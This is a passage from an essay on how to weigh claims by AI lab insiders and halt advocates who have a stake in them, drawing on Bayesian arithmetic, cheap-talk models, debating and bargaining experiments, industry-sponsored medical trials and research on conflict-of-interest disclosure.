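Wang's move to Meta gave him a new reason to want fast progress in AI, but it had no bearing on whether the United States was in a race with China. Rejecting a claim because of the speaker's situation is a mistake that logicians call "circumstantial *ad hominem*", as in "Amodei sells AI, so China isn't racing".

The writer C. S. Lewis described a similar mistake in 1941. He named it "Bulverism" after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. A Bulverist assumes that opponents are wrong and goes straight to explaining why they believe what they do. People do this when they say that lab leaders believe in a race because it makes them rich, without first showing that there is no race. They also do it when they say halt advocates fear extinction because their donors pay them to.

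Listeners often have to rely on a speaker's word. A senator cannot inspect an unreleased model or judge on their own how soon AI research will run without people. The speaker's interests then matter because they affect how likely the speaker would be to make the same claim if it were false.

### What an interested expert's word is worth

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China is racing to AGI, and then hears a disinterested expert say that it is. Such an expert would say so 90 per cent of the time if it were true and, by mistake, 20 per cent of the time if it were false. Out of 1,000 cases, China is racing in 300, and the expert says so in 270 of them. The expert also says so in 140 of the other 700. The claim is therefore true in 270 of the 410 cases where the expert makes it, so the listener's belief should rise to about 66 per cent.

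An expert who profits from a claim would make it more readily, say with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false. If the listener starts with a belief of 30 per cent, then in 1,000 such cases the expert would make the claim 285 times when it was true and 560 times when it was false. Hearing it should therefore raise the listener's belief only to 285/845, or about 34 per cent. The expert's interest removes nearly all the weight of the testimony, but it is not a reason to believe the claim less than before. Belief should fall only if the expert were more likely to make the claim when it was false, and a financial interest does not normally have that effect.

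The figure of 0.8 could describe either a liar or an honest person whose interests would have led them to believe in the race whatever the evidence. Showing that Amodei or Aschenbrenner is sincere is therefore not enough to give his claim full weight. A listener also needs some reason to think that he would have reached a different view if the facts had been different.

It would take nine interested experts, each judging independently, to shift the listener's view as much as one disinterested expert. But the officials and researchers behind the chip controls, for example, did not judge independently.

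These probabilities are invented, and much of the disagreement between insiders and halt advocates is about what they should be. A harsh critic might think an insider would make the claim with probability 0.95 whether or not it were true, which would make the testimony worthless. An admirer might lower the chance that an insider would make the claim if it were false from 0.8 to 0.3, which would raise the listener's belief to about 58 per cent.

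### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether it is true or false. It can still carry information if the speaker and the listener share some interests. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information it can carry.

In the standard example of their model, applied here to AI, the urgency of the race is a number between 0 and 1. Every value is equally likely, and only the insider knows the true one. The insider sends the government a message, and the government chooses how strongly to respond, also from 0 to 1. The government wants its response to match the true urgency, while the insider wants a response higher than that by an amount *b*, the insider's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wanted.

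Complete honesty cannot last in this situation. If the government took reports at face value, an insider with a bias of 0.05 who saw an urgency of 0.40 would report 0.45. Once the government learned to subtract 0.05, the insider would have a reason to add more. The government can believe the insider only when the report is vague and gives a range for the urgency instead of an exact figure. It then responds with the midpoint of that range.

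The ranges must leave the insider no reason to lie. If the truth lies exactly on a boundary, the insider must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, so the insider's preferred response (the boundary plus *b*) must fall halfway between the midpoints of the two ranges. This makes each range 4*b* longer than the one below it. Dean (2017) works through the algebra in *Cheap Talk* for a bias in the opposite direction. If the lowest range has length *d*, then *N* ranges have a total length of *Nd* + 2*N*(*N*−1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *d* must be positive, *N* messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N*−1)*b* < 1.

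With a bias of 1/20, at most three messages are possible, because 2 × 3 × 2 × 1/20 is 0.6, which is below the limit of 1, while 2 × 4 × 3 × 1/20 is 1.2, which is above it.

| Message | True urgency | Government's response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The most alarming message is also the vaguest. It covers more than half the scale, because an insider who leans towards alarm will also send it in many middling cases. Reassurance from the same insider is much more precise. Wolitzky (2024) similarly says in *Lecture 4* that a speaker biased upwards can credibly "confess" to the lowest value.

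Once the bias reaches 1/4, the insider cannot credibly send even two distinct messages, and the government learns nothing. It also learns nothing about urgency from an insider who wants the strongest possible response whatever the truth is, but such an insider may still be believable about other things. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products who wants only to make a sale. The seller cannot credibly say that both are excellent but can credibly say which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By the same logic, a lab that would profit equally from cheaper electricity and cheaper chips could be a good guide to which is scarcer, though not to whether the government should pay for either.

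A claim can also be more credible when speakers with opposing interests agree on it. Anthropic gains if chips stay out of China, and Nvidia gains from selling them there, so a fact about Chinese chipmaking that both accept deserves more trust than if only one of them had stated it. Their agreement that America must win deserves less trust, because that claim helps both companies argue for the policies they prefer.

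In this simplified model, the government knows the size of the insider's bias, the insider has no conscience, and nobody can check the message. The model fits labs' claims about their unreleased AI systems fairly well, but it fits their claims about China less well because outsiders can examine China's published plans, power stations and chip supplies.

### Costly signals and bets

Listeners learn nothing from talk when everyone would say the same thing. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a firm that asks applicants how good they would be at the job. All of them would say they were good, so a good applicant has to show it by doing something that a bad one would not find worthwhile.

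The strength of a costly signal depends on how much less likely an insincere speaker is to send it than a sincere one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a lab means what it says. A sincere lab would turn down a certain contract 50 per cent of the time, and an insincere one 10 per cent of the time. If the lab turns it down, the observer's estimate should rise to about 68 per cent. But if refusing would also please staff and customers, an insincere lab might do it 40 per cent of the time, and the estimate should rise only to about 35 per cent. So it matters whether Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms also helped it recruit.

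In principle, a speaker could make a claim more credible by destroying money in public. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on earlier work showing that such "money burning" can allow communication that talk alone cannot. Reducing the interest itself is more practical. In Crawford and Sobel's example, halving a bias of 1/10 to 1/20 raises the number of possible messages from two to three. Anthropic's founders would reduce their interest by keeping their pledge to give away most of their shares.

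Bets have the advantage of paying only if a particular belief turns out to be true, but they are useful only when that belief is the one in dispute. Aschenbrenner's fund was mostly a bet on demand for AI rather than on China. A bet about the race would have to depend on something observable, such as whether China will pool most of its advanced chips in one state project before 2029.

Two people can bet on human extinction if the one who expects it takes the money first, since nobody could collect afterwards. Someone who thinks extinction by a certain date is 70 per cent likely should be willing to accept $100 now and repay up to about $333 after that date if people are still alive, ignoring ordinary interest. A lender who puts the chance at 5 per cent would expect to get back about $316. Few people could make such a bet large enough to matter, and the lender would have to trust the borrower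 to pay.

A large bet can show that a speaker believes a claim, but not that the claim is true, because people who have talked themselves into a belief will bet on it too.

### How advocacy and interest bend beliefs

Competitive debating is an unusually clean test of whether people come to believe what they argue, because organisers assign the sides at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, covering 19 motions. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, and just before they spoke, the researchers asked them how likely certain relevant facts were to be true, with prizes for accuracy. For a debate about free movement in the European Union, for example, one question was how likely it was that more than 35 per cent of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area did their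 country more harm than good.

The two sides had agreed before the draw. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters considered facts that helped their own side about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They also rated their side's chance of winning the same debate in other rooms about 6 points higher, although their own skill could not affect the result there. Hearing the opposing arguments for an hour did not remove either gap. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. Experienced debaters were only about half as biased about facts, but just as overconfident about their side.

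These debaters' beliefs shifted even though they had no financial reason to prefer either side of a motion. People at frontier labs argue the same side for years among colleagues who agree with them, which could produce a larger shift, though nobody seems to have measured it. But the effect in the experiment was small, with both sides moving about equally and ending up only 3 or 4 points from neutral. A shift of that size could not turn a sceptic into someone who wants a national crash programme. Schwardmann and colleagues also found that debaters scored higher when they happened to believe their assigned side. If the same is true in politics, labs that choose their most persuasive people as spokespeople will tend to choose the most convinced ones.

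Larger biases appear when people interpret ambiguous evidence about their own case. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes experiments in which pairs of students received the same 27 pages about a road accident. One student played an injured plaintiff claiming $100,000 and the other played the defendant. Both predicted what a judge had awarded and earned a reward for being close. In earlier experiments, plaintiffs' predictions were on average almost twice as high as defendants'.

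In one version, students who read the file before learning which side they would take made predictions that were much closer together. Schwardmann and colleagues note that a later replication found an effect about half as large, which is still considerable. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. They also found self-serving judgments of fairness outside student experiments, in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

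These experiments are closer to the insiders' situation than the debates are, because the evidence about China is also ambiguous and the people reading it have a stake. Amodei and his critics, for instance, drew opposite conclusions about chip controls from DeepSeek's R1. But a student who has just received a role has no earlier opinion about the accident. Many insiders had views on AI and China before they joined a lab or started a fund, and in that respect they are more like the students who read the file before learning their role.

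Warning the students about the bias did nothing. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought themselves immune. Listing the weaknesses in their own case worked far better. In an experiment with 49 pairs, it cut the average gap between the two sides' predictions from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35 per cent to 4 per cent. An insider who admits a conflict of interest has therefore probably not corrected for it, but one who sets out the best evidence against a race may have partly done so.

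### Sponsored research

Medicine has the best evidence on how money affects expert conclusions. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

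Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that a product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 of 100 independent studies reported that a product worked, about 76 of 100 sponsored ones would. Yet the sponsored studies did no worse on the usual quality checks, and did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received the treatment. Lundh and colleagues infer a bias that the standard checks cannot detect. Companies may also choose to test products that are more likely to work, which would be a form of selection, like AI labs hiring people who already agree with them.

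More recent figures show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 per cent of those with mixed funding.

A sponsor's interest seems to influence conclusions more easily than measurements. Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in others. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, for example, found that animal experiments on these cholesterol-lowering drugs measured larger benefits when they had no industry money. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 others, though this difference could be due to chance.

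The comparison with AI is loose because a drug trial has a control group, a measured outcome and often a protocol written in advance, while a policy paper about China has none of these. Its writers have more freedom to choose and interpret evidence, so the bias could easily be larger. The medical evidence also suggests that a lab's recommendations deserve more suspicion than its figures.

### Why disclosure is not enough

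The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, showed how this can go wrong. They asked students to estimate the value of the coins in six jars after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. These estimators earned more for accurate guesses and were advised by other students who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, and others when it was too high.

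Cain's dissertation contains the full results for the 147 students. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

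Disclosing the advisers' conflict of interest made their advice worse. Advisers exaggerated their private estimates by about $3 when the conflict was not disclosed, and by about $7 when the estimators knew of it. The estimators trusted the advice less after disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average guess was close to the true average only because guesses that were too high and too low cancelled out, and individual guesses were further off.

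Most of this exaggeration was deliberate. The advisers' private estimates hardly differed between the three groups, so the advisers, unlike the debaters, had barely persuaded themselves of what they said. People who know the right answer and distort it for money are more like the insincere insider some halt advocates describe than like the true believer.

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, suggest two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest backfires. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and they may feel free to mislead someone who has been warned. Listeners rarely know how much to discount, and they may also feel awkward about rejecting the advice. In another experiment, 52 per cent of people took a bad recommendation when the adviser's conflict was secret, and 81 per cent took it when the adviser had disclosed the conflict,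 partly because refusing would have looked like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when they could decide in private. An official who meets a lab's chief executive in person may feel similar pressure, but a reader of an essay is unlikely to.

The evidence of harm to listeners is not settled. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore followed up the coin study in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Sunita Sah successfully replicated the 2011 study in 2019 and found little or no effect on the people who received the advice. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), Cain and Banker acknowledge that experiments disagree and argue that disclosure works best in those that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

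Aschenbrenner's openness about his firm was still better than concealment, because it let readers look for someone without the same interest. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people took conflicted advice more or less at face value on its own, but gave it less weight when they also received advice from someone without a conflict. The comparison helped only if both pieces of advice arrived together, both were clearly labeled and the conflicted advice was obviously biased. Debates about China rarely meet these conditions, and experts on frontier AI with no stake in it are hard to find.

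### Halt advocates' own incentives

Advocates of a halt have incentives too. If staff at PauseAI US, ControlAI and MIRI concluded that researchers could control superintelligence, they would have little reason to keep their jobs, and donors who give because they fear extinction might stop giving. A campaigner who came to agree with Amodei would also lose standing among colleagues and friends, which may be harder to bear than losing a salary.

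Halt advocates have far smaller sums at stake than people at the labs, but this does not make them impartial. The debaters' beliefs shifted when they had nothing to gain except a better score. Interest should count against a claim according to how much the speaker would lose by changing their mind, and a campaigner with no other career may personally have as much to lose as a wealthy founder.

The same arithmetic applies to both sides. If someone at a campaign group would warn of extinction with probability 0.95 if the danger were real and 0.8 if it were not, the warning should raise a listener's belief in the danger from 30 to 34 per cent, as the interested insider's claim did. The warning could still be true, and the strength of Bensinger's argument that nobody knows how to control superintelligence depends on the reasons given for it.

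Campaigners' incentives also affect what they say about China and their opponents. A halt is easier to defend if Beijing is not racing, so a campaigner's assurance on that point should count for less, just as a lab's warning should. Accusing lab leaders of greed or a hunger for power can also attract supporters and donations. Elmore's organisation benefits if people distrust Anthropic, which is another reason to want a source for her account of Amodei's plan.

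Some halt advocates have a good answer to the charge of self-interest. Those with technical skills could probably earn much more at a frontier lab, so their choice to campaign is evidence that they believe in the danger. But the RAND analysts who went without pensions also believed in the danger they described, and the missile gap did not exist. Selection also affects both sides, since campaign groups attract people who already think that AI will probably kill everyone.

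Insiders and halt advocates do differ in what they gain from success. A lab that persuades a government there is a race may receive contracts, cheaper power or protection from its rivals, whereas a campaign group that persuades a government to stop superintelligence may no longer be needed. That gives the group's staff some reason to keep people alarmed rather than to win, though few people who expect to die if they lose would act on it.

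### Working rules

The best way to deal with a speaker's interest is to check the claim without relying on the speaker. Anyone can compare what OpenAI says about Chinese power stations with energy statistics, and a specialist who reads Chinese can see whether a government plan mentions AGI. If these checks support the claim, the speaker's motives no longer matter. Szilard's fear of a German bomb was sincere and reasonable in 1939, but only intelligence from Germany could show whether it was still justified in 1942.

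When nobody can check a claim, it helps to know what the speaker thought before acquiring a stake. The students who read the file before learning which side they were on were less biased. For the same reason, Aschenbrenner's 2023 statement that America must beat China deserves more weight than anything he has written since he started the fund. An old opinion can still be wrong, and a speaker who has repeated it for years while being paid to hold it may have stopped looking for evidence against it.

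Statements against a speaker's interest are worth seeking out. In the example with the interested expert, the claim that China was racing raised the listener's belief by only about 4 points, but if the expert had declined to make it, that belief should have fallen from 30 to about 10 per cent. Liang Wenfeng's admission that DeepSeek lagged its American rivals is credible because he made it while asking investors for money. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also went against their own interest when they gave their plan low odds, which makes those odds credible. But a statement can go against one interest and serve another. When Amodei warns that AI companies are a threat, he may alarm customers, but he also supports Anthropic's reputation for candour.

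Listeners should separate the facts a speaker asserts from the policy the speaker recommends, because a single speech about China often contains both.

| Claim | Who can check it | How much the speaker's interest matters |
|---|---|---|
| China added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 | Anyone with energy statistics | Hardly at all |
| Chinese models are a certain number of months behind | Outside testers, once the models are public | A little |
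| AI will soon do most of a lab's research | Mainly the lab, with some outside measurement | A lot |
| The first country to build superintelligence will gain a lasting advantage | Nobody yet | A lot if the listener relies on the speaker's confidence, hardly at all if the listener can judge the argument |
| The government should therefore give AI companies tax credits | Economists can check the likely effects, but the choice also depends on values | Most of all |

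A listener can accept the first claim and reject the last.
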